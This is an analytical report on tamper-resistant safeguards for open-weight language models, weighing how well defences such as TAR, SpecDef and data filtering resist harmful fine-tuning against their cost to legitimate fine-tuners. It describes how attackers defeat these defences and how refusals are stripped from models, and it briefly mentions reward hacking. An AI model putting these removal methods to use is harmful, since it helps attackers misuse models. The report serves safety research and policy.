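Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal onerous. They consider it unclear whether even that would meaningfully hinder misuse. An attacker pays to remove the safeguard only once and can then share the stripped model, whereas every legitimate fine-tuner pays separately. If a safeguard added $5 to each of 1,000 harmless training runs, legitimate users would pay an extra $5,000 in total, while one attacker's bill would rise by perhaps $68.

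### Tuning defences against a weaker attack

Hossain and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether defences meant for weaker attackers burden legitimate users less. Most of the defences they rebuilt for TamperBench had failed against full-strength attacks, but the original developers had designed several of them to stop weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues therefore created a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data.

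For each unprotected model, they first searched 40 configurations of this attack for the most damaging one. They then looked for the defence settings that left the model least harmful after that attack. Finally, they searched again for the best weakened and full-strength attacks on each protected model, so a defence could not succeed just because it fitted one attack. They tested Booster and the simplified TAR on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

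Under the weakened attack, the tuned Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The tuned TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the loss of ability in five of the six combinations of defence and model. For example, the loss with Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct shrank from 14 points to 8. Against the full-strength attack, every version still had a harmfulness score of 0.82 or more.

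These results suggest that a defence aimed at a weak attacker can burden legitimate users less, but they don't show how that burden changes with the attacker's strength. Hossain and colleagues had not tuned the default settings against the full-strength attack, so they were comparing tuned and untuned defences, and tuning alone could explain the smaller losses. Both versions also failed against the full-strength attack, so the experiment doesn't show how much a defence that withstood it would burden legitimate users.

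A better test would be to tune the same defence separately against attacks of, say, 64, 500 and 5,000 steps, and find the settings that stop each attack with the smallest loss of ability. If no settings stopped the 5,000-step attack, the loss at that level would remain unknown.

The weakened attack resembles an accident more than a deliberate attack, because 98% of its data is harmless. An insurer could train on a similar mix if its claims files contained a few abusive messages. But the attack lasts only 64 steps. The clinical scribe's largest pass took about 940 steps, almost 15 times as many, so a defence tuned to 64 steps might not protect a medical group from its own mistakes.

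Some safeguards may reduce the harm that legitimate users cause by accident, with almost no downside. CRL did this without making Llama-3-8B-Instruct less capable, though it hardly hindered malicious attacks. After harmless fine-tuning, the protected model's average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the original.

### A cost curve for suppressed knowledge

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, come closer to measuring how the burden on legitimate users changes as safeguards get stronger. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights from scratch, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used part of the removed text for one suppression step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting that text. A multiplier, c, sets the strength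 of these steps.

They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until it predicted medical text as well as a model trained without filtering. The table shows how many tokens this took. Its last two columns show how much worse each model did than the unfiltered model on biology questions before fine-tuning, measured by the rise in loss on the correct answers.

| Weights | Tokens, filtering only | Tokens, with suppression | Biology loss, filtering only | Biology loss, with suppression |
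|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | +0.49 | +1.01 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | +0.30 | +0.73 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | +0.44 | +0.59 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the required training by about 20. General users were little affected, since loss on ordinary web text was at most 0.04 higher than in the unfiltered model (about 4% higher perplexity). Loss rose more on biology text because biology overlaps with medicine. The developer also needs about 2% more compute for training.

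To trace how resistance changes with general loss, Glarou and Jaggi varied the suppression strength, c, in the three smaller models. At first, stronger suppression made the medical knowledge much harder to restore and raised the general loss only slightly. Beyond a certain strength, users bore a rising general loss for almost no extra resistance. Larger models gained more resistance for the same loss, and their resistance levelled off at a higher point.

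Starting suppression 60% of the way through training, instead of at the beginning, raised the 521-million-weight model's resistance from 13.5 to 16 times that of filtering alone. The general loss stayed the same, but the extra biology loss rose from 0.70 to 1.02. A developer who looked only at the general loss would miss that biology groups were getting a noticeably worse model.

Even the highest resistance in the table, 2.09 million tokens, is small. It is about 0.01% of the largest model's original training tokens. The clinical scribe's fine-tuning uses 32 examples of 6,000 tokens each per step, so it would reach that total in about 11 steps. None of these models would stop a novice with a working script and suitable data.

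A medical group would need the same 2.09 million tokens as the attacker, because medicine is the restricted subject. That is a small burden for a group like the one that trained the scribe on 180 million tokens. But that much training might not fully restore the model's medical ability. Glarou and Jaggi continued the training to about 16 million tokens, and the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

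The trend with size is encouraging, but it comes from only four small models, each trained once. It is risky to assume that a model with 100 billion weights would resist attack far longer, or that the results for medicine would hold for a hazardous subject.

### The price of undoing SpecDef

When Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five layers of GPT-OSS-20B, setting α to 10,000 made every training run collapse, but setting it to 1,000 let some attacks succeed. At the lowest learning rate, runs with the weaker setting either succeeded or collapsed after about 16 steps on average, while the unprotected model took 580 steps to become harmful. The researchers found no intermediate setting that reliably made attacks somewhat harder while still allowing legitimate fine-tuning.

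Above the threshold, raising α barely affects people who only run the model, since the model's test scores hardly change even when α is a billion. It also doesn't affect fine-tuners who use ordinary methods, because they already can't fine-tune the model. These effects alone might suggest that a developer could stop everyone by choosing an enormous α.

Rosati and colleagues prove that this doesn't work against an attacker with enough knowledge and computing. Let M be the largest stretch factor (singular value) in any of the model's weight matrices. The attacker can reduce it to

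M^(1/k)

by making the treated part of the model about k times as large. If training works normally once the largest factor is no more than T, the attacker needs

k = log M / log T

Suppose T is 100. When M is a million, k is 3. If the developer raises M to a trillion, k becomes 6, so a millionfold increase in the defence only doubles the size of the model the attacker has to train.

Under standard assumptions about how networks are built, Rosati and colleagues prove that a developer can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. They also show that the attack on SpecDef works on every defence that raises curvature this way. They conclude that security against determined attackers requires methods that do something other than slow training down.

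The sizes below come from SmolLM2-360M-Instruct with SpecDef applied to every layer. They are relative to the protected model, which was already more than twice as large as the original.

| α | Approximate model size needed to restore training |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 times |
| 1 million | 6 times |
| 10 million | 10 times |

Increasing α a hundredfold multiplied the resources an attacker needs by about two and a half. Those resources are modest because the model is small. Rosati and colleagues describe an enlarged version with 4.99 billion weights, which increased memory use from 1.63 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Without SpecDef, attackers could remove the original model's refusals within ten steps. If the enlarged model also needed ten steps, the training would take 75 seconds.

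A legitimate fine-tuner who wanted to undo SpecDef and restore normal training would face the same slowdown as an attacker, and would often lose more time in total because harmless runs can be longer. At these speeds, a 940-step run would take almost two hours instead of 42 minutes. The fine-tuner would also need to know how to undo the defence. A skilled attacker knows how by definition, but a hobbyist following an online guide probably doesn't, and an insurer might have to hire someone who does. SpecDef could therefore stop many harmless users while a capable attacker got through.

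How much work SpecDef creates for an attacker depends heavily on how many layers the developer treats. When Rosati and colleagues protected a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker needed only one to three extra layers, even with α set to a billion. Treating more layers makes the attack harder, but it also makes the released model larger and slower for everyone. The burden on legitimate users therefore rises steadily with protection, though in memory and computing rather than in the model's ability.

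These figures may also overstate what an attacker has to pay. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef doesn't hide its changes, so an attacker might find a simpler way to undo them. They expect even high training costs to deter only attackers with little skill or money.

### Costs that buy little protection

Other safeguards have a drawback for users that stays the same however strong the attacker is. BECON left Llama-2-7B's MMLU score almost unchanged, but lowered its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 76.3% to 71.7%, and on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, from 59.0% to 55.3%. The model's TruthfulQA score rose by almost four points.

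Legitimate users face these drawbacks even if attackers can easily get past the defence. A tenfold increase in the learning rate defeats BECON, and Nguyen and colleagues found that even a fivefold increase raised the share of malicious questions that got a harmful answer from 1% to 34%. With RepNoise, just doubling the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.0001 raised that share from 10% to 55%. Trying another learning rate takes very little skill, so these defences mainly protect against people who never change the settings.

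Nguyen and colleagues warn that stronger versions of BECON may reduce general ability further, but they do not report how ability changes as the defence gets stronger, so it is unclear whether the loss grows steadily or levels off as it does with suppression.

CTRL, T-Vaccine and TAR's strongest setting are clearer examples of safeguards that damage a model badly and give little protection. CTRL and T-Vaccine ruined the Llama models' general scores and barely reduced harmfulness. TAR's strongest setting lowered general knowledge more than it improved protection.

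TAR's measured benefit also depends on the grader. TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score by only 0.12 according to Hossain and colleagues' main grader. A second grader made the protection look much larger, giving the TAR model an average of 0.41 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the unprotected model. But specific and convincing answers get higher harmfulness scores, and a model that has lost almost half its ability will probably write worse answers of every kind, including harmful ones. Some of TAR's apparent protection may therefore come from the same damage that makes it unattractive to legitimate users.

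A mistake in how the developer builds the safeguard can also make the model worse for legitimate users. Training software keeps a running record of past adjustments to guide the next ones. Glarou and Jaggi's method keeps one record for ordinary training and another for suppression. When they used a single record for both in their smallest model, the extra loss on biology papers jumped from 0.57 to 25.6. Resistance to attack barely changed, falling from 1.7 to 1.6 times that of filtering alone. On release, the single-record model appeared to have much less medical knowledge, but a few steps of fine-tuning removed nearly all of the difference. A developer who judged the safeguard by its scores on release might choose the single-record version, even though it is far worse for biologists and no harder to attack.

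How much data filtering harms legitimate users depends on how much text the developer removes. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong filter reduced general knowledge slightly more than the weak one, but it was not clearly better at reducing knowledge of hazardous biology on the stricter tests. Although these tests measured knowledge before any attack, their results give little reason to expect that removing more text would stop a more capable attacker.

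How long filtering lasts depends more on what the attacker knows. Rosati and colleagues tested a rescaling that takes little compute, and it removed most of the filtered model's measured advantage. The threshold for filtering therefore separates attackers who know how to make that change from those who don't. Discarding more medical papers wouldn't move the threshold, but biology and medical groups would lose more knowledge with each paper removed.

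## Do legitimate users move to unprotected models?

Some legitimate users would probably move to unprotected models, but nobody seems to have measured how many, and no study isolates tamper resistance as a reason for choosing one model over another. There has been little to study because researchers have tested these safeguards mainly on small, older models, not on the flagship releases that businesses choose between. The available evidence is indirect and comes from people who strip the refusals out of open-weight models, changes in which models people fine-tune, and an image generator that many users rejected in 2022 after its developer filtered the training data more strictly.

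### The argument about social pressure

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* predicts that harmless users would undo a defence that blocks all training, because fine-tuning is valuable to businesses and researchers. The paper offers no data on this.

Removing a safeguard for harmless reasons could do more damage than an attack. A hobbyist who found an easy way to make a SpecDef model trainable again would probably post the method online with instructions, whereas an attacker may prefer to keep it private.

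But a frustrated user can also accept a worse result or choose another base model (the model that fine-tuning starts from). An insurer whose training run collapses under SpecDef has no result to accept. It could hire an engineer to enlarge the model and restore training, or download an unprotected model the same afternoon for free. Switching would be cheaper for most users, so the pressure may mainly lead users to leave. Removing the protection makes more sense when the protected model is much better than any substitute, or when somebody else has already removed it.

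Legitimate users would face more pressure to move to unprotected models if developers prevented training in more subjects. The paper mentions health, law and finance as areas where developers might one day want to do this, and many legitimate fine-tuners work in those fields.

### How many people strip safeguards

Several researchers have counted the models on Hugging Face that were modified to remove or weaken their refusals. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) covers more than 700,000 language models on the site. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, used a language model to sort search results into models newly stripped of refusals and compressed copies that run on cheaper computers.

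| Count | Stripped models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj, to September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 2025 | 11,598 | about 179 million |
| 10a Labs, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471, plus 8,164 compressed copies | not given |

The 179 million figure is the number of models multiplied by their average of 15,461 downloads. It is four times Sokhansanj's total, probably because the two studies included different models and a few popular ones can account for most of the downloads. The tenth most downloaded model in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a programming assistant called StarChat-β, had 2.6 million downloads. Its developers at Hugging Face had a legitimate reason for training it on conversations without refusals, since they found that this made it more helpful with code.

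Even the lower total is slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's most popular models. But the stripped models made up about 0.4% of the two million models on the site. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because people often download a model again when they run it on a new machine.

It is harder to find out what people want these models for, because they run them on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them (WYSU, 2026). 10a Labs looked at 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend stripped models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or for writing malware, and 75% as ambiguous. About 37% of the projects were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. Some of the ambiguous projects may be legitimate. For example,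 a program that summarizes court files could reasonably need a model that will discuss violent crime.

Some of these projects may have chosen their model because it was easy to get, rather than because it lacks refusals. About 30% use a family called Dolphin, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, a program for running models at home, which makes Dolphin available with a single command.

Stripping has also become easier. Until November 2025, it took some knowledge of how a model works internally. Then a free tool called Heretic reduced it to one command, and the number of newly stripped models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. With a similar tool for a tamper-resistant safeguard, the insurer and the hobbyist could remove the safeguard without understanding how it works.

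These figures show that many people will remove a safeguard that annoys them when removal is easy. They are much weaker evidence about tamper resistance, because refusals interfere with using a model and not with training it. Sokhansanj's data on Microsoft's Phi models hint at what happens when safeguards are harder to remove. Phi models made up 3.5% of the stripped models before March 2025 and 1.4% afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's refusals may be more deeply embedded and that people who found them hard to remove gave up. If so, these people switched to other models instead of trying harder. But Sokhansanj did not test this explanation, and Phi may have become less popular for other reasons.

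### Users who accept restrictions

Most people seem to leave the refusals in place. In September 2025, Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of stripped models. The official Qwen and Llama models each had more than 320 million at that time, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open-weight models. Stripped models are even rarer among those that businesses rent. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models on other companies' computers. The hosting companies' rules may partly explain this.

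Users have also accepted stricter licences. Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that licences allowing any use make up a shrinking share of Hugging Face downloads, and that licences that list forbidden uses have mostly taken their place. But these restrictions have very little effect on harmless users. A clinic can agree not to build weapons and then train its model exactly as before, whereas a safeguard that makes training fail affects it whatever its intentions.

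### Why fine-tuners choose a base model

Fine-tuners change models quickly. Lambert and Brand tracked new fine-tuned models and adapters on Hugging Face by the base model their makers listed. In December 2023, 57% were built on models from the French company Mistral. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Over the same two years, Qwen rose from 1% to 69%, while the combined share of all European developers fell to 4%. The data cover only public uploads, so a model an insurer trained on its claims files and kept private would not appear.

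Quality probably explains these moves better than tamper resistance does, because all three model families relied on ordinary refusals. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, since people tend to pick the best model available. Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones on two general rankings in late 2024, and most new fine-tuning moved to them over the next year.

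Size also matters because it determines how much a model costs to train and run. Models with fewer than ten billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Alibaba releases Qwen in many small sizes. Lambert and Brand also credit Llama 3's success to its range of sizes and permissive licence. Sokhansanj adds that Qwen handles many languages well and comes with thorough instructions for fine-tuning.

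Price better explains why people choose open weights in the first place. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index and cost 60% as much. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, describes very large savings when a permissively licensed open model can do a given task. However, two open-weight models of the same size usually differ little in price, so a loss of quality would matter more in choosing between them.

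Safeguards could therefore drive users away even if no user named them as a reason in a survey. A business comparing models would see a lower score or a failed training run, conclude that the model was weak, and choose another. Many of the safeguards researchers have tested lower a model's scores by more than the gap between competing models.

A developer could test this more cleanly by releasing the same model with and without a safeguard on the same day, under the same licence, and counting what people built on each. It can't do this with a dangerous model, because attackers could use the unprotected version. But it could run the test on a small model, with the safeguard applied to a harmless subject instead of a hazardous one.

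### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The best-known case of users rejecting a more restricted model is Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that Stability AI released in November 2022. Before training, the company discarded images that a classifier rated more than about 10% likely to be sexually explicit. Users soon complained that the new version drew people badly and responded poorly to the names of artists and celebrities, which had worked well in version 1.5. The filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, so it hurt illustrators who had no interest in explicit images.

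Stability AI released version 2.1 two weeks later. In its announcement, the company acknowledged that the filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training images. It had continued training the model with the filter set to discard only images that the classifier flagged with at least 98% confidence.

Many users stayed with version 1.5 even after Stability AI relaxed the filter, and the filter was not their only reason. The company had also replaced the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the prompt, and it blamed this change for the weaker response to artists' names. Prompts that people had refined for months gave different results, and add-ons trained for version 1.5 did not work with 2.0. Outside programmers also kept building for the version that people were using. ControlNet, a popular 2023 method for specifying features such as a figure's pose, came out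 for version 1.5 first.

The case suggests that harmless users can push a developer to weaken a safeguard within two weeks. It is weaker evidence about how users respond to limits on fine-tuning, because the filter didn't stop people from fine-tuning version 2.0. Users objected to what the model had lost before any fine-tuning. They could also easily keep using version 1.5, which was free and already on their computers.

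### The reception of gpt-oss

The nearest counterpart among language models is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion weights. Its data filter, which Casper and colleagues report was ineffective, doesn't seem to have kept users away. By May 2026 people had downloaded the smaller model 68.3 million times and the larger one 37.8 million times. Both led their size classes in Lambert and Brand's figures, the larger one with about six times as many downloads as its nearest rival.

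OpenAI's models seem to have been less popular for fine-tuning than their many downloads suggest. From May 2025 to March 2026, Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about 10% of new fine-tuned models and adapters, substantially more than any other family except Qwen. OpenAI's share must therefore have been well below 10%.

There are simpler explanations than the safeguards for why fine-tuners chose other models over gpt-oss. OpenAI released no gpt-oss model with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and most fine-tuners want something smaller. It also published most of the weights in a four-bit format, which people generally have to convert before training. And Qwen already had guides, tools and experienced users when gpt-oss was released.

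### What users could switch to in late 2026

Anyone who leaves a protected model today has good alternatives. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. The Chinese model was therefore about three months ahead.

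Amazon (2026) published percentage scores for Ergo and several competitors on DeepSWE, a public programming test, and on software tasks from its own business that it had kept out of the training data.

| Model | Country | DeepSWE | Amazon's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | United States | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | China | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 67.3 | 51.3 |
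| Mistral Large 4 | France | 59.1 | 39.4 |

These margins are small, so a safeguard that reduces Ergo's ability could lower its rank. If a safeguard lowered Ergo's DeepSWE score by five points, Ergo would fall behind GLM 5.3 as well as Kimi. A seven-point drop on Amazon's own tasks would put it behind Kimi.

Some users may stay with a protected model because of where it was made. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon's customers had specifically asked for an open-weight model from an American provider. A bank that avoids Chinese models would have to compare a protected Ergo with Inkling 2 Small, which scores about 7 points lower on DeepSWE and 14 points lower on Amazon's tasks. The bank might accept a moderate loss in performance, but it would be much less likely to accept training that failed, because Amazon's customers also say they want open weights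 so that they can customize a model with their own data.

Hobbyists and small clinics have different options because Ergo, with about 1.1 trillion weights, is far too large for them to train. For models under ten billion weights, the obvious substitutes are the small Qwens, which account for 44% of downloads in that range, and older models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Meta released that model in 2024, and by May 2026 it had 152.4 million downloads, more than any other model of its size.

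Some users would switch to closed models instead. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so a business that switched would often get a more capable model. But it would lose control over its data, so many medical groups could not switch. This kind of move is the least worrying for safety, because the closed model's developer still filters and monitors its use.

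### How switching affects safety

Attackers can choose an unprotected model whatever legitimate users do, so a perfect safeguard on any open-weight model but the best would hardly affect them. If Amazon protected Ergo, for example, attackers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher. If Moonshot AI perfectly protected Kimi, currently the best open-weight model, attackers could fall back on Ergo and lose about three months of progress in general ability, by Raschka's measure.

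That estimate changes if a lower-ranked model is the best at a particular harmful task. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity in October 2026, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If an American developer had protected its own model against misuse for hacking, intruders could still have used GLM-5.3, and so could any security engineer who found the protected model too hard to train.

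If a safeguard drives legitimate users to a competitor, the developer has less reason to include it next time, though attackers gain no new option. The developer pays for the safeguard, and it publishes weights partly so that other people will build on them. Stability AI reversed most of its filtering after two weeks of complaints.

The people who write software and guides would also follow the users, as they did with version 1.5. That would make the protected model even less attractive, including to fine-tuners the safeguard barely affects. Biology and security groups, whose work these safeguards hinder most, would probably leave first. If they published their fine-tuned models, anyone could download a model with expert training in a sensitive field and no tamper-resistant safeguard.

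Undoing the safeguard for harmless reasons has a more direct effect. A single vaccine researcher who restored a model's trainability and shared the result with colleagues could end the protection for everyone, because once somebody uploads a stripped model, others copy it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every stripped original, often under different accounts and on more than one site. One account that had made 936 of these copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the count, but removing an account does not remove copies elsewhere.

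If the leading developers agreed to protect their models, users would have fewer unprotected models to switch to. But the agreement would have to include Chinese companies, and people could keep using the unprotected models they already have. The popularity in 2026 of a Llama model from 2024 suggests that many users would be content with an old model for years, particularly for simple work such as drafting letters.

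Finally, users who switch lose any protection against accidentally weakening a model's refusals. An insurer that downloads a stripped copy, perhaps because the original wouldn't discuss violent injuries in claims files, starts with most of the model's refusals already removed. In Sokhansanj's tests, stripped models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for unmodified ones. If the insurer later used that model in a chat window on its website, customers could get help with fraud.

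## Which attackers should a developer design against?

With today's methods, a developer should usually aim to prevent accidents and stop novices, using only safeguards that hinder legitimate fine-tuners very little. No outside test has shown that a safeguard stops skilled attackers, so a developer who tries to stop them hinders legitimate fine-tuners for protection that may not exist. Where a single misuse could kill thousands of people, withholding the weights is more dependable than any safeguard built into them. Some researchers would still design for the worst case, while others would build in very little protection and rely on defences elsewhere in society.

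### Designing for the worst case

Qi and colleagues describe two ways to judge a safeguard. Average-case safety concerns ordinary users, who might accidentally remove the safeguard and deploy a less safe model. Worst-case security means that no adversary can remove it by any method. They say most stakeholders want both but care more about security. If a model can help someone cause critical harm, one successful attacker is enough to cause it, even if the safeguard stops all the others.

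Some simple arithmetic supports this view. Suppose that 100 capable attackers each have a 5% chance of defeating a safeguard, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

To keep that chance below 10%, the developer would have to hold each attacker's chance to about 0.1%. Any attacker who succeeds can also publish the stripped model for the other 99 to use. Qi and colleagues therefore note that a safeguard can make attacks harder on average without providing any worst-case security.

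The main reply is that nobody knows how to build a safeguard this strong. An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune them, delete some of them or change the model's structure, and a developer can't test every combination of these changes. Rosati and colleagues have proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of defences that slow training. They add that even a large training bill wouldn't deter a state that wanted to develop weapons.

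A developer can still test a model against the worst case before release. It would hire skilled people to remove the model's safeguards, measure how much the result helps with tasks such as modifying a pathogen, and withhold the weights if it helps too much. This policy affects legitimate fine-tuners only if the model fails, in which case they don't get the weights at all. Such tests have been rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before releasing it.

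### Designing for accidents and novices

Rosati and colleagues make a similar distinction between a "safety regime", which has no adversary, and a "security regime", in which motivated attackers have varying skills and budgets. They think resistance to training could help a developer avoid liability as well as accidents in the safety regime. They also mention reward hacking, in which a model earns reward during reinforcement learning by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests its code must pass. A model that resists training might learn fewer of these behaviors.

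The best argument for this target is that a developer can reach it with few drawbacks. CRL, for example, modestly reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning with no measurable loss of general ability.

A safeguard against novices may last only until somebody uploads a stripped copy of the model, because novices then don't need any skill to get around it. Stripped copies hardly affect a safeguard against accidents, which can last as long as people use the official weights. The insurer who starts from the official model still has the safeguard, whatever else is on Hugging Face.

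A weak safeguard can also create false confidence. A company might cite it to justify releasing a model dangerous enough to need much stronger protection, and a regulator might accept the argument. Qi and colleagues warn that flawed tests can mislead policymakers in this way. The developer can reduce this risk by saying exactly which attacks the safeguard withstands and which it doesn't.

### Building in little and relying on other defences

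A developer has little reason to burden users with a safeguard if its open-weight model barely adds to what attackers can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls this addition "marginal risk" and measures it against what people can do with closed models or older tools such as web search.

Kapoor and colleagues use six steps to assess how much open models add to the harm from misuse. The analyst describes the threat and the likely attackers, estimates how much of the harm already happens without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily society could defend against the added harm, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six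 of the studies were incomplete.

They also applied the method to automated searches for software flaws, and judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. But they judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Fine-tuned image models had made such pictures easy to produce without expertise, many of the models ran on a laptop or phone, and no defence looked adequate.

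Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding on software flaws now looks out of date. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for such flaws with open models. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new AI capabilities have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Anthropic warned in September 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this warning. Even so, a judgment that a release adds little risk can become wrong within two years, and the developer can't take back the weights.

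The comparison can also become too lenient over time. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, each looks acceptable by itself, but together they raise it by 63%. And the method doesn't show whether a safeguard is worth the burden it puts on a vaccine group. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't compare the benefits of openness with the risks, account for what is lost when a model isn't released, or cover unforeseen dangers.

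The US government took a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). After considering 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions on open weights nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, track how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and prepare to act if the risks grew. It also conceded that the evidence might appear only after developers had built or released a dangerous model.

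More recent statements still tend to oppose bans. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company has never advocated one and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't cede the field to China. That plan would work only if people chose the safer models, so the safeguards couldn't inconvenience them too much. *Media Monitor* cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute as saying that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. A safeguard that blocks fine-tuning works against that aim because it lets the developer again decide what people can do with the model.

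People who favour building few safeguards into the model usually want stronger defences elsewhere. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made "societal resilience" one of four main areas of safety research, and they say prevention alone is not enough once weights are public. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and software makers can repair flaws faster. These defences put no burden on fine-tuners, and they also work against attackers who use another developer's model. But the developer doesn't control them and can't be sure they will be ready when the model comes out.

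### Rating a safeguard like a safe

A developer that designs against something weaker than the worst-case attack needs a clear way to say so. Qi and colleagues point to the safe ratings set by Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organization. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the buyer knows that better tools or more time might open it. For AI safeguards, the developer would describe a similarly limited attack, and testers would try everything within those limits.

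A label for a safeguard against novices might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker tier | Novice |
| Methods | Published scripts for full fine-tuning or LoRA, at any learning rate |
| Resources | $200 of computing, 1,000 harmful examples and 20 attempts |
| The safeguard fails if | The model fulfils over 20% of harmful requests and keeps 90% of its general ability |
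| Not covered | Rescaled weights, added layers, copies that others have stripped |
| Cost to harmless users | 5% more training steps on office tasks, 60% more on biology |

The number of attempts matters because luck plays a large part in fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues repeated the original test of the noise-based safeguard RepNoise with the same model, data and code, but shuffled the training examples. Over five runs, a different order could be enough to defeat the safeguard, and results with TAR were similar. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who tests only once could easily miss the weakness.

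The comparison with safes has limits. A safe that resists for fifteen minutes is useful when an alarm might bring the police, but nobody interrupts an attacker working on a downloaded model, so skill, money and data are more useful measures of resistance than time. An attacker can also share a model stripped of its safeguards with everyone, while a burglar has to break into each safe separately. The developer would therefore have to withdraw the rating for novices as soon as a stripped copy appeared.

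A thicker door barely inconveniences a safe's owner, who has the combination, but a legitimate fine-tuner of a safeguarded model has no combination and must get through the same defence as an attacker. The label therefore needs a line stating how much the safeguard hinders harmless users.

### A break-even example

The choice of tier depends on the harm at stake, as this example with invented figures shows. Suppose people will use an open-weight model for 10,000 legitimate fine-tuning projects. Without a safeguard, the expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) is $3 million from novices and $10 million from experts.

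The developer can choose between two safeguards. The low-tier one costs each project $100 and stops 60% of the novice harm. The top-tier one costs each project $5,000 and stops 80% of the novice harm and 5% of the expert harm. The net gain from either is

(1 − s) × (harm stopped) − (number of projects × cost per project)

Here s is the share of attackers who would use an unprotected substitute instead. They are assumed to account for the same share of the harm. If s is zero, the low tier prevents $1.8 million of harm at a cost of $1 million. The top tier prevents $2.9 million at a cost of $50 million. The table also shows the results if the expected expert harm is $2 billion, which could represent a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $2 trillion disaster.

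| Situation | Low tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Expert harm of $10 million | $0.8 million gain | $47.1 million loss |
| Expert harm of $2 billion | $0.8 million gain | $52.4 million gain |
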